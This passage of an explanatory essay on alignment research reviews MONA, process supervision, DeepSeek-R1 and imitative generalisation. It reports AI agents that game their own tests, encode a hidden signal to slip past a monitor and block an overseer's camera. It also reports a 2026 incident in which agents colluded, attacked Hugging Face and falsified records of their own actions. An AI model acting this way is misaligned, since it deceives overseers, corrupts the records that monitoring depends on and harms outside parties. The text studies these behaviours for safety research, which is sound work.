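*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of voting on the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models that worked through the puzzle in a single long answer did well with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

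Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, called GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, separately for each move. Each call supplied the winning strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER accepted a move once that move led by three votes. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

MAKER also discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand short replies. Discarding these replies helped most with errors that tended to recur at the same step. With a more forgiving filter, the first two votes were both wrong at many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Even with the strict filter, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

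This is strong evidence that errors need not accumulate when a task has the right form. But the researchers supplied the strategy, the whole position fit into a short prompt, and MAKER could count votes by matching identical moves. Two good summaries of a chapter would almost never be identical, so voting on them requires a way to judge whether they mean the same thing. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to make one, and in this experiment they tested only execution. In early trials on multiplying large numbers, they also had models propose ways to split the problem and vote on the proposals. They called the results promising but left open which important problems can be split at all.

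They also argue that tiny steps are safer, because a model that sees one small task is easier to confine and audit and has less chance to collude with other copies. Christiano had made a similar case for low-bandwidth overseers. He later raised the concern that harmless small steps can together carry out a harmful plan that someone else supplied, and this concern still applies.

### Knowledge that only the model has

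More people and more votes don't help if nobody in the tree knows the relevant fact. A model trained on huge amounts of data may learn patterns that no human has noticed. Developers can train it only on questions where humans can recognise a good answer, so it may learn to answer as a human would, even when what it has learned would support a better answer. Its overseer may approve a plan because she doesn't know something the model has learned.

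Beth Barnes, who worked on the problem with Christiano at OpenAI, explained a possible solution in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, published in 2021. The idea is to search for something a human could read that would let her use what the model has learned. In Barnes's example, the labellers know what dogs are but can't name the breeds. They have a set of labelled photos, D, in which every husky stands on snow, and want to label a second set in which some huskies stand on grass. An ordinary network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a photo mean "husky", because this works perfectly on D.

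Imitative generalisation instead looks for written instructions, z, in four steps:

1. People judge how plausible different instructions are, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People judge how likely each label is for a photo if the instructions are correct, and a model learns to predict those judgements too.
3. A search uses both models to find the instructions z\* that are plausible and also fit the labelled photos:

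$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

4. People use z\* to label examples from the second set, and a final model learns to imitate them.

Here x is a photo, y is its label, and P_H is the probability that a human would assign. In practice, people would compare pairs of options, because few can report such probabilities directly. During the search, the developers keep collecting judgements on the current candidate instructions, so that neither model has to extrapolate to unfamiliar kinds of instruction.

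Suppose "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a photo with white pixels at the bottom" both score −20 for fit. If people give the first a log plausibility of −15 and the second −40, the totals are −35 and −60, so the first rule is chosen. The final model then learns from people who applied that rule to huskies on grass, so it never has to generalize from snow to grass on its own, which is where the ordinary network goes wrong.

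A large amount of misleading data can still outweigh a human's judgment of what is plausible, because the method works like Bayesian updating from that human's starting beliefs. If the snow rule fitted each photo better by 0.03, a thousand photos would add 30 to its score, which is more than the difference of 25.

Barnes called the method more a research proposal than an algorithm, mostly because nobody knew what form z should take. A text that contained everything a vision model has learned would be enormous, and people might need amplification or debate to use it. Searching through texts is also hard because there is no gradient to show which changes would help. Some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may be impossible to put into words efficiently.

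Another option is for z to be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then use the network without understanding every calculation. But the notes might be wrong, since a note that calls the snow detector a husky detector would fit the training photos equally well. The hope is that people would find this note implausible when they saw that the detector responded to snow but ignored ears and tails. Judging this for a large network depends on the same interpretability tools that Hubinger wanted for checking myopia.

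### Judging the steps of a calculation

Other researchers worked on a simpler problem, in which people can check every step and the only doubt is whether checking is worth the effort. Process supervision rewards the steps of a piece of work, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths problems.

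People marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and a reward model was trained on these labels to predict whether a solution was still correct at each line. Training the solver with this reward model was myopic because each line was its own episode. The system sampled 96 versions of the next line, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there. The solver then learned to imitate the chosen lines. One alternative kept whole solutions that reached the right answer. Another chose whole solutions using a reward model trained only on final answers.

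| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A few examples, then reward for right answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| A few examples, then reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions, then reward model trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions, then step judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding right answers directly left many more cases in which the answer was right but the reasoning was bad. A reward model trained only on answer labels removed most of this problem. Surprisingly, its scores agreed more closely with the human labels for each line than with the answer labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to their dataset. Their figures for faulty reasoning are also noisy. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to agree on a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough. The corresponding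 range for the step judge is 0.5% to 7.1%.

In early trials, they also used the reward model to pick one line at a time when answering test questions. The rate of wrong answers was 1 to 2 percentage points higher than when the reward model chose among complete solutions. A line can be correct without helping to solve the problem, which is easier to see when the solution is finished.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. Labelers gave 800,000 labels to individual steps in 75,000 solutions. To make the labels more informative, the researchers mostly showed labelers wrong solutions that the current judge had rated highly. The finished judge scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct.

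This step judge chose correctly on 78.2% of 500 competition problems when given many solutions to each. A judge trained on final answers did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The step judge's advantage grew with the number of solutions available. On more than 200 questions from newer science and maths exams, the step judge was right 72.9% of the time, the answer-trained judge 63.8%, and the most common answer 61.3%.

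The two judges had trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also used the large step judge to label identical datasets for smaller models, and step labels still gave better results. But they deliberately did not train the solver to raise the judge's scores. A judge that picks well among at most 1,860 solutions from a fixed model may still fail when a solver is trained over millions of attempts to score higher.

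### DeepSeek's return to outcome reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek concluded that such judges do fail. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on training a model to reason at length, describes an early version called R1-Zero, which was given no human examples of reasoning. Training rewarded R1-Zero when a program confirmed that its final answer to a maths problem was right or that its code passed tests. It also rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its answer, but not for reasoning in any particular way.

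For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions, and training compared their rewards r with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then strengthens every part of the right solutions with a weight of 1.7, including false starts that the model later corrected, and weakens every part of the wrong ones with a weight of 0.6.

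During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives without anyone showing it how.

DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning, for either steps or results, because the solver learned to exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to keep up would have taken a lot of computation. The researchers had also tried step-level reward models and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, lists two more of their reasons: a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to determine.

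They also argued that copying human reasoning stops a model from finding better, less human ways to think. R1-Zero shows that human examples aren't necessary for strong results in maths, but not that they do harm. The final model, R1, first trained on thousands of examples written in a human style, and the researchers reported that this worked better than starting without them.

People found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. A reward for keeping to one language made reasoning easier to follow but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for open-ended requests, where a program can't check the answers. It added them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

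### How developers score a step

Research on step-level scores continued after R1. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rStar-Math, in which a model learns to tell more promising steps from less promising ones during a tree search. DeepSeek had also abandoned tree search, because it was too hard to train a model to estimate the value of each partial solution. *DeepSearch* (2025) brought a form of tree search back into training and gave every step in the tree a value.

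DeepSeek's complaints have held up fairly well. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step judges usually fail on maths harder than the standard datasets. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques earned a process reward for matching human ones. Late in training it began repeating the same critique, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using learned step scores as the main reward for this reason, and proposes step-level supervision gated by a verifier.

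Human labels are expensive, so many developers calculate step scores from results. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one such method, Math-Shepherd, which continues a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step might score 0.75. The score is useful, but it lacks the safety advantage that proponents of short-sighted training wanted, because it estimates the eventual result. A step can score well because it often leads to the right answer, even if no human would have approved of it. Ngo's argument that approval can turn into a forecast of reward applies directly here.

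The problem is worse for agents that act in the world. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and that developers then have to estimate this from the outcome. In the bathroom renovation, hiring the tiler who never mentions damp would get a high score because renovations that begin that way tend to get high marks on day 30.

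Formal checks can assess a step without relying on the final outcome or on a judge that is easily fooled. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives each operation a declared contract and uses a program to check whether the step satisfies it. LeanPRM takes its labels from Lean, a proof checker, and uses them to train a judge that reads proofs in ordinary language. That judge is still a learned model, but its labels are more reliable than ones produced by another model. Both methods work only where someone can write down what makes a step correct, which is possible for a proof but not for most of a renovation.

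### Long reasoning and amplification

Training a model to reason at length and then training another on the results closely resembles amplification and distillation. A model that can use thousands of tokens can split a problem into parts, solve them in turn and check them, much as a human with many copies of the model would. The long answer is usually better than a quick one, so it can serve as training data. Uesato and colleagues used a similar loop, in which a search finds better solutions and the solver learns to imitate them, and they also called the imitation step distillation. DeepSeek trained several smaller models to reason in the same way as R1, and these outperformed their ordinary versions.

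Unlike imitative amplification, which trains the model to copy a human's answer, R1's training strengthens whatever reasoning came before a correct answer. Repeating it leads towards whatever policy earns the most reward, not towards HCH as repeated imitative amplification does. Hubinger's reasons for trusting imitative amplification were about how people would behave in HCH's tree, so they don't apply to R1.

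How much this matters depends on what the model can affect. When R1-Zero solves a maths problem, its earlier tokens influence only its later ones, and it has little to exploit apart from the answer checker. When developers train agents with tools on the same kind of reward, the training also reinforces early actions that make a later score easier to get. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models on tasks with tools and found that R1-Zero exploited flaws in 13.9% of cases, while DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model, did so in 0.6%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in more than outcome training and some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, had a rate of zero.

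DeepSeek trained smaller models solely to imitate R1's output. R1 learned from outcomes, so Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators of humans are probably safe does not apply to these models.

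## 2025 to 2026: short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Training that rewards each step of a task is still far-sighted if the algorithm also credits each step with later rewards. An agent can then gain by doing one step badly to make the next one easier. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) to remove that incentive. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and the overseer's forecast of its later usefulness.

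In a post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish between foresight that comes from optimisation and foresight that comes from the reward. Ordinary RL relies mostly on the first kind. Under MONA, all the foresight that training supplies comes from the overseer, so training reinforces a plan only if it makes sense to her. The method is meant to prevent reward hacks that she can't recognise.

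### Two objectives and a small example

At step i, ordinary RL looks for the action that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where T is the last step. MONA looks for the action that maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The change to the training code is small. Developers collect runs in the usual way, cut them into episodes of one step each, add the approval to the reward if it isn't already there, and apply the usual update.

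The two objectives can disagree. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and gets a score for the tests, then writes the program and gets a score for passing them.

| | Score for tests | Score for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary RL without discounting trains on the total score, so the agent learns to write trivial tests, which total 1.8 against 1.5 for honest ones. MONA trains the test-writing step on its own score, so the agent learns to write honest tests, which score 0.9 against 0.8. To get the same result from ordinary RL, the overseer would have to score trivial tests more than 0.4 below honest ones, because they make the second step easier and raise its score by 0.4. She would need to understand the trick to know that. Under MONA, she only has to score honest tests consistently higher, by any margin.

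Filan asked Lindner what would happen if the overseer gave both kinds of test the same score, as an overseer who checks only whether tests are correct might. Training would then favour neither, and the model's existing habits would determine which kind it wrote. Filan did not find this reassuring, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write.

Lindner agreed that training would apply no pressure either way, but he did not expect a model to start out writing trivial tests. He also thought exact ties were unrealistic. In DeepMind's experiment, a language model scored the tests. Its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness, but he suspected that it gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, as a person probably would. The team never ran a version that scored correctness alone, so nobody knows how much any such bias contributed. MONA does not require an overseer to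 detect a hack, but the hack's first step must look slightly worse to her than honest work.

### What a MONA agent gains by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues also draw an episode as a graph, with arrows from each action to the state it produces, from each state to the next, and from states to rewards. An agent has a control incentive on part of the graph if it could score higher by controlling that part directly. They prove that such an incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that part, to a reward that the agent's objective includes.

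An ordinary agent's objective includes every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive on every state and reward until the end of the episode. A MONA agent has a control incentive only on the next state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. It can still gain by misleading the overseer, because approval is part of its objective.

The proof is short because the graph contains the crucial assumption that no arrow runs from later events back to the approval. If developers calculate approval from what happens later, the graph is wrong and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also describes only the training objective, not the aims of the trained model.

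### Looking more than one step ahead

Developers can choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. With a horizon of M steps, the agent maximises the immediate rewards of those steps plus the overseer's approval at the end of them:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^{I}(s_j,a_j) + r^{A}(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\Big]$$

Setting M to 1 gives MONA. Unlike discounting, this formula leaves out more distant rewards, but they can still have an indirect influence when M is greater than 1. For example, today's action gets credit for tomorrow's reward. That reward depends on what the agent does tomorrow, and training shapes that choice using rewards from the day after. Farquhar and colleagues think this indirect influence is probably more benign than optimising the distant rewards directly, but they say its effects are hard to predict.

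A longer horizon usually makes an agent both more capable and more likely to hack. Lindner gave Filan a counterexample, in which an agent chooses once between two paths and then just collects the rewards:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

A one-step agent takes the upper path, because 1 is better than −1. A two-step agent compares −9 with 9, takes the lower path and ends up far worse off. An agent that counts all three steps takes the upper path again.

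A short-sighted agent can stumble into a long hack in the same way, if the hack's first move scores well. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because they expect few bad long-term plans to look good at the start. But they could not prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hack. Lindner said the team had looked for assumptions that would support a strong guarantee but found none it was happy with.

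### Tests that any program would pass

The researchers tested MONA in environments they had designed to make ordinary RL visibly go wrong. In the main comparisons, MONA and ordinary RL received the same feedback and differed only in how far back training passed rewards to earlier actions.

In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The agent earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers measured real performance with separate, high-quality tests that the agent never saw. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to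 improve it. They trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking strongly. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times on an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The length penalty probably encouraged this, since a program without a sorting command is shorter. The agent later settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. It earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did much worse on the hidden tests. The MONA agent sorted the list, and its real performance improved throughout training.

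Signs of trouble appeared before the training curves clearly showed any hacking. In one problem, the agents had to write a program that capitalised the first and last letters of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested its program only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also used whole sentences.

The incentive to cheat was stronger here than in the invented case, because the score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the program. With this weighting, the invented numbers would give ordinary RL a total of 0.69 for honest tests and 1.08 for trivial ones. The weighting doesn't change which tests MONA prefers, because MONA never adds the two scores. The researchers also checked that both agents had tried hacking strategies during training, but the MONA agent did not learn them.

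### Loan decisions and a hidden signal

The loan task tests whether an agent will hide information from a monitor. The model reads an invented loan application and summarises it without giving the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application from that summary alone. The researchers generated the data so that cash flow predicts the correct label 70% of the time and nationality 100%. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relies on cash flow averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the most it can score without using nationality. A second model reads the whole summary and deducts up to 1 for direct or indirect references to nationality.

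The researchers ran each method with five seeds. The ordinary agents scored well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, these agents' performance fell sharply, so nationality must have been influencing their decisions. They had learned to convey it through subtle differences in how they presented the other facts. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect them.

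In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still encoded nationality instead of mentioning it. The researchers think that Gemini was reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and that this affected what it tried. Farquhar and colleagues elsewhere compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. The loan task is good evidence that ordinary RL can teach an agent to communicate secretly with its later self, but the reversed run makes it poor evidence that the monitor taught the agent to hide.

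The researchers also checked whether this hack took two steps. They gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and compared the copy's decisions with the agent's. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well, so the summaries alone were enough to sway a decision. Later the agent did clearly better than the copy, because it had learned both to write the signal and to read it.

Filan wondered why the MONA agent hadn't learned to read accidental traces of nationality in the summary. MONA removes the incentive to plant a signal, but training still rewards the agent's second step for correct decisions, so the agent has a reason to use anything informative that the summary happens to contain. Lindner guessed that the training had been too weak for the agent to learn to find such traces, and said that it might with stronger training.

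The task was also easy in that each application contained only about five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. Lindner agreed that a long application and a short summary would probably have hurt the MONA agent, because nothing rewarded it for choosing the facts that the decision would need. In that case, he would have added an overseer to rate whether the summary included those facts.

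### Blocking the camera

To study longer plans, the researchers used a 4×4 grid containing two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one of the boxes, it can push both into the hole.

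The immediate reward doesn't measure progress towards the hole, so here the researchers added a separate approval score. They calculated an ideal policy that pushes one box into the hole, and approved each action according to how well that policy was expected to do afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't bring the ideal policy closer to its goal, so it earns no extra approval.

The researchers varied the horizon from one step to the full 50-step episode. With perfect approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, agents began to block the camera, first from positions where this took the fewest steps. In another version, where blocking the view took up to three boxes, the horizon could be longer before hacking appeared if more boxes were needed. In practice, developers won't know how long the shortest hack is, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon.

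Adding random noise to the approval made short-sighted agents less competent, so they had to look further ahead. Lindner recalled that agents still did the task without hacking over a fairly wide range of horizons, from about five to fifteen steps. The noise did less harm than he had expected. But random errors are a mild test, because they don't consistently favour any particular hack. An overseer with a systematic bias towards the first step of a hack would be more dangerous, and Lindner said it is an open question whether real overseers have such biases.

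These results came from an exact calculation of the best policy. Neural networks trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, showed the same contrast in ten runs per method. The researchers also applied MONA to a network that always hacked, and the network unlearned the hack in about as many training steps as learning the task from scratch had taken. This suggests that MONA doesn't work only by steering an agent's early experiments away from the hack.

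Another environment, described in an appendix to the paper, gave inconclusive results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but always returned to competitive bidding, and they also bid competitively under MONA. The paper's positive evidence therefore covers only single agents whose earlier steps help their later ones.

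Lindner acknowledged that no one would build a coding agent the way the team did. The team had started with more realistic environments but had trouble at the time getting any multi-step RL to work on language models. The experiments show that MONA can prevent a multi-step hack that ordinary RL finds, but they provide little evidence about how much useful ability a real agent would lose with MONA.

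### Where the approval comes from

MONA's safety argument depends on approval that doesn't use the action's actual results. Farquhar and colleagues changed the loan task to test what happens when approval does use them. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Because the copy never learned, the agent couldn't develop a shared code with it. But the agent could still learn what swayed the copy, and it soon wrote summaries that led the copy to use nationality without mentioning it. When the researchers changed the applicants' nationality, the decisions changed too. Multi-step hacking had returned even though the optimisation was still myopic.

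For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues rule out step scores that developers calculate from results, as in Math-Shepherd. They describe six alternatives, listed here from safest to least safe. The middle column shows how each one applies to the renovation assistant's choice of tiler on day 3.

| How the overseer forms her approval | The tiler on day 3 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She predicts how she would finish the task herself | Would this tiler help the homeowner if she managed the job from here? | The agent learns only plans that she could carry out |
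| 2. She predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Is hiring him a sensible move for the assistant? | She gives no credit to good plans that she can't understand |
| 3. She asks a stronger predictor | Forecasters bet on the day-30 mark | They may foresee a high mark without telling her that it depends on hidden damp |
| 4. She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality | She runs the rest of the job with this tiler and marks the result | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack without realising it |
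| 5. She lets the agent finish it in a simulator | The assistant completes a simulated renovation | The incentives are close to those of ordinary RL, except that the agent can exploit only what the simulator includes |
| 6. She lets the agent finish it in reality | She waits until day 30 | This is ordinary RL |

Farquhar and colleagues expect option 2 to be the right choice in many cases, and the main experiments used this kind of approval. The frozen decision-maker in the modified loan task shows the danger of option 4.

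The overseer could spend months researching one action before making her forecast, since training doesn't have to happen in real time. She could also ask the agent to explain why its action is a good idea. This might reveal a useful plan she would otherwise have rejected, but it gives the agent another chance to mislead her.

Outcomes can also influence the agent through the overseer's training. In the discussion of the team's post, a reader proposed having a weaker, trusted model act on a stronger model's advice and learn from the results. Another participant replied that the weaker model would learn to always accept the advice, and so would no longer limit what the stronger one could do.

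### A test of learned approval

Heath (2026), an independent researcher, began to explore part of this range in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He first analysed data DeepMind had released from its camera experiment, then trained agents on approval from a learned model in place of the ideal one.

| | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% |
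| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows confirm what the released data contain, but they do not come from an independent repetition of the experiment. For the last row, Heath trained two simple classifiers on 512 examples. One estimates the probability that an action leads to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it leads to a hack. The approval is the difference between the two probabilities.

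The absence of hacking in that run is weak evidence of safety. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and usually failed to push the box into the hole, so it may not have learned to hack yet. Heath acknowledges this and adds that longer training might either restore the agent's ability to do the task or bring the hacking back. He also ran most configurations only once.

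Another limitation of his design as a test of MONA is that someone has to identify and label hacks to train the second classifier. MONA is supposed to work when nobody can do that, so even a full-length version of this experiment would test an easier problem. A closer test would train the approver only on judgements of how sensible an action looks, then check for hacking without telling the approver what hacking is.

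Lindner wanted to see MONA tested on agents that people are trying to make useful, including models that reason at length before answering. The main team has since moved on to other work. A reader asked for a comparison on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack, and a team member replied that the team would like to see one too.

### Choosing the size of a step

MONA does nothing to prevent single-step reward hacking. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote honest tests and then a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged such programs because they need a separate line for every test.

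Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to handle than multi-step ones. An agent has fewer ways to fool an overseer with one action, and developers can make steps small enough to limit the damage each one does. Over many steps, an agent can also reach situations no human has seen, where people may trust the numerical reward more than their own understanding. This practical argument fails if a single step is large enough to do serious harm.

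Lindner suggested using the largest step in which the model can't do catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. For example, developers might rate a research agent's approach after an hour of work instead of rating its result after a day. He said the usual training of chatbots on human ratings is already close to MONA because it generally optimises one response at a time. The safe step for a much more capable system might be very short, but nobody knows its length.

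Very small steps cause other problems. In the discussion of the post, a reader worried that an agent trained on approval for each click would learn clicks that look good but achieve nothing. A respondent gave the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu, but she can see the history, so she should next approve going back and then opening the booking page. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. The respondent recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action and letting one step contain perhaps a hundred small actions.

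Another participant considered applying the method to long written reasoning. Human raters would compare possible next steps with the help of debating models, and would mark down any leap they couldn't follow, even a correct one. This would keep the reasoning understandable but could make it longer and slower. The participant thought the scheme would work until the reasoning became too long or too clever for the raters to judge.

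### Doing better than the overseer

Unlike an imitator, a MONA agent can do better than the person it learns from. Suppose a renovation manager always books the plumber before the electrician and can expect a final mark of 6. If someone suggests booking the electrician first, he sees that this order could earn him an 8. An imitator still books the plumber first, but a MONA agent trained on his ratings books the electrician first. It can improve on his habits in this way at every step.

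In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent always does at least as well as the expert. They define the approval of an action as the return the expert would get by taking over after it. Choosing the action with the highest total of immediate reward and approval is then a standard policy improvement step, which never lowers the expected return from any state. If the approval instead comes from an optimal policy, the agent is also optimal.

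The proof assumes the approval is exactly right, while a real expert can only estimate what he would achieve. It also measures performance by the reward in use, which may be the wrong one. The theorem therefore shows that one-step training doesn't limit an agent to its overseer's level, but not how far past that level a real agent would get.

In both language-model tasks, the MONA agent's true score rose during training, although the overseer, which supplied part of the feedback, was another copy of the same model. A team member took this as a sign that the agent was finding actions that the overseer would not have chosen. The coding result is weaker evidence, because only the agent had instructions to program badly. Some of the feedback also came from running programs and checking loan decisions rather than from the overseer.

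Filan, who follows computer Go, thought AlphaGo's surprising move 37 against Lee Sedol was a weaker example of a lost discovery than it seems. Lee considered it carefully, and commentators soon began to see its point, though they remained unsure it was the best move. Filan thought a top professional of the time might have rated it highly. He found some of the new opening moves from later programs harder to appreciate. People often needed to look about ten moves ahead to see why these worked, but that is still a small part of a 200-move game.

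Lindner replied that a team of experts could debate an unusual move before rating it, which might save some of these discoveries. He did not claim that MONA could match the best system that outcome training might produce, but he hoped it would be good enough for work such as alignment research. The approval would be expensive, but good ratings for early steps can help an agent find useful strategies sooner.

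### The case for using it now

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring for existing systems instead of MONA, because they expected that developers could detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. In the discussion of the post, a team member wrote that there was little serious reward hacking of any kind, let alone multi-step reward hacking.

That description no longer fits the most capable agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

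Many of them had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they organised large joint projects to deceive the automated scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

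The agents took a long series of steps aimed at a score, many of which would have been useless alone. They did this in an evaluation, so it was not reward hacking during training. The falsified records are also a problem for the advice to rely on monitoring, since monitors that read transcripts need accurate ones. After this incident, the 2025 view that developers could leave MONA for later seems harder to defend.

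It is unclear whether MONA would have helped. METR did not examine the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's planned remedies, so its findings don't establish why the agents acted this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour. If rewards for long-term results did reinforce it, MONA would at least have removed that incentive. But these agents were also working for one another, and DeepMind has tested MONA with more than one agent only in the auction experiment, which was inconclusive.

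## 2022 to 2026: the aims models learn from near-term signals

MONA's theorem is about what training rewards, and a model trained on a near-term signal may still learn a long-term aim. The most widely used near-term signal is next-token prediction, which language models train on first. The pseudonymous researcher janus argued in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* that this signal gives a model no reason to consider the effects of its output but does reward thinking ahead. For example, a model can better predict a chess player's next move by working out how the opponent would reply.

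### How later tokens shape earlier computation

At each position in a text, a transformer, the type of network behind language models, computes internal activations called hidden states, and it can read the hidden states from earlier positions. The error at position 20 therefore depends partly on what the network computed at position 5, and training adjusts that earlier computation too. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ stands for the network's parameters as used at position i, training follows the gradient

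$$\nabla \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, while those with j > i improve later predictions, sometimes making the current one worse. In janus's example, a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" immediately starts retrieving facts such as its location, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much of this preparation occurs. They distinguished two ways earlier hidden states could help later predictions. In pre-caching, the network computes something that is useful only later. In breadcrumbs, the features that help now also happen to help later. To tell the two apart, they trained networks without the j > i terms. These networks can still use their earlier hidden states, but training never shapes those states to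 help later predictions.

They first tried an artificial task that rewards preparation. The network reads a series of random numbers, each with a switch. If the switch is off, the right answer is the current number. If it is on, which happens with probability p, the answer is

$$\sin(10x_{n-1}) + \sin(10x_{n-2}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10})$$

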